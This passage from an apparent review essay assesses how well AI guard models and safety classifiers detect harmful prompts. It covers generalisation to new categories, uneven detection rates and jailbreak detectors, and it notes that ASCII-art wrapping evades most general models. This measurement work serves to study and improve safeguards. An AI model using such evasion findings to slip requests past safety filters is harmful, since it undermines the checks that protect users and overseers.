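Performance hardly dropped on three of the four topics, a much better result than the MOOD guard's 31% average on withheld failures. But some topics were newer to the model than others. A second topic about harmful misinformation stayed in the training data, so the model had still learned from prompts similar to the disinformation ones. Requests for copyrighted text probably have less in common with other harms.

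The drop for copyright is also larger than it looks. The dataset's description suggests that the test prompts for each topic were all unsafe. If so, precision is automatically 100%, and an F-measure of 62.2% means the classifier caught only 45% of the copyright violations, down from 77%.

Ghosh and colleagues make a broader claim, that a guard model can generalise to risk categories defined only when it is in use. They added dialogues about staying on topic to the training data, then tested the model on four categories missing from its training policy:

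| New category | F-measure, safety data only | With topic-following data |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 72.2% | 74.8% |
| Legal advice | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Medical advice | 89.5% | 94.1% |
| Sexual or otherwise unsuitable image requests | 69.9% | 77.2% |

The added dialogues helped in every category, but the categories were not entirely new, since the training taxonomy already included "Unauthorized Advice" and "Sexual". The test prompts were also artificial. The experiment shows that a guard model can apply a new description to a harm similar to those in its training data, which is easier than recognising a harm unrelated to them.

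Training a model to follow rules does not replace training it on examples of harm. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports that training only on varied policies, with no safety taxonomy, was not enough to match the best results on safety tests.

*ProGuard* (2025) tests whether a model can tell when a harm falls outside its list of categories. It removes half of the categories from a taxonomy and asks the model whether each unsafe item fits one of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, both now old, tended to force items into the remaining categories, much as an ordinary classifier does with an unknown class. ProGuard's own model did better, though the task remained difficult. This ability would help reviewers notice that they need a new category, but it applies only to items a model has already recognised as unsafe.

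### Uneven detection of familiar harms

Guard models also miss some harms in long-established categories. Waibl and colleagues tested 24 systems on 1,100 clearly harmful prompts in 11 categories and 300 clearly harmless ones. Average detection ranged from 66% for "integrity and quality", which includes taking credit for a colleague's work, to 91% for harm to minors.

Individual systems were more uneven. OpenAI's moderation endpoint caught 95% of prompts about physical harm but 38% of those about manipulation, a category missing from its 2022 taxonomy. Missing categories don't explain every gap, however. GPT-5.2 caught 99.8% of cyber prompts but only 67% of self-harm prompts, and self-harm is hardly a new category for a model to be trained on. Its boundary between safe and harmful may be in a different place. With 100 prompts per category, each of these figures could be off by up to about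 10 points.

The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard caught 89.0% of harmful prompts overall, compared with 94.9% for the best system, a version of Qwen3Guard. Neither flagged any of the 300 harmless prompts. With a sample that small, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 1.3%, or 13,000 false alarms a day in the example. The rate could be higher in real traffic, which contains many messages that are less obviously harmless.

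Jailbreaks wrap a request in a form meant to get past safeguards. In tests, dedicated jailbreak detectors had a median false alarm rate of 50% on harmless requests wrapped in the same way, compared with 14% for general-purpose models. The dedicated detectors seem to react to the unusual form, just as a novelty score wrongly flags harmless Swahili. But general-purpose models had a median detection rate of only 10% when the request was drawn in ASCII art.

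A general-purpose model can also judge harm without a list of categories. Waibl and colleagues tested four such models with both a one-line question asking whether a prompt was harmful and a longer instruction that named all 11 categories. Three of the four were more accurate with the one-line question. GPT-5.2 scored 93.9% with the short question and 89.8% with the list, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the list, scoring 84.5% compared with 74.5%. A broad question might catch a harm that nobody has named yet, but this comparison did not test that because its prompts covered only familiar harms.
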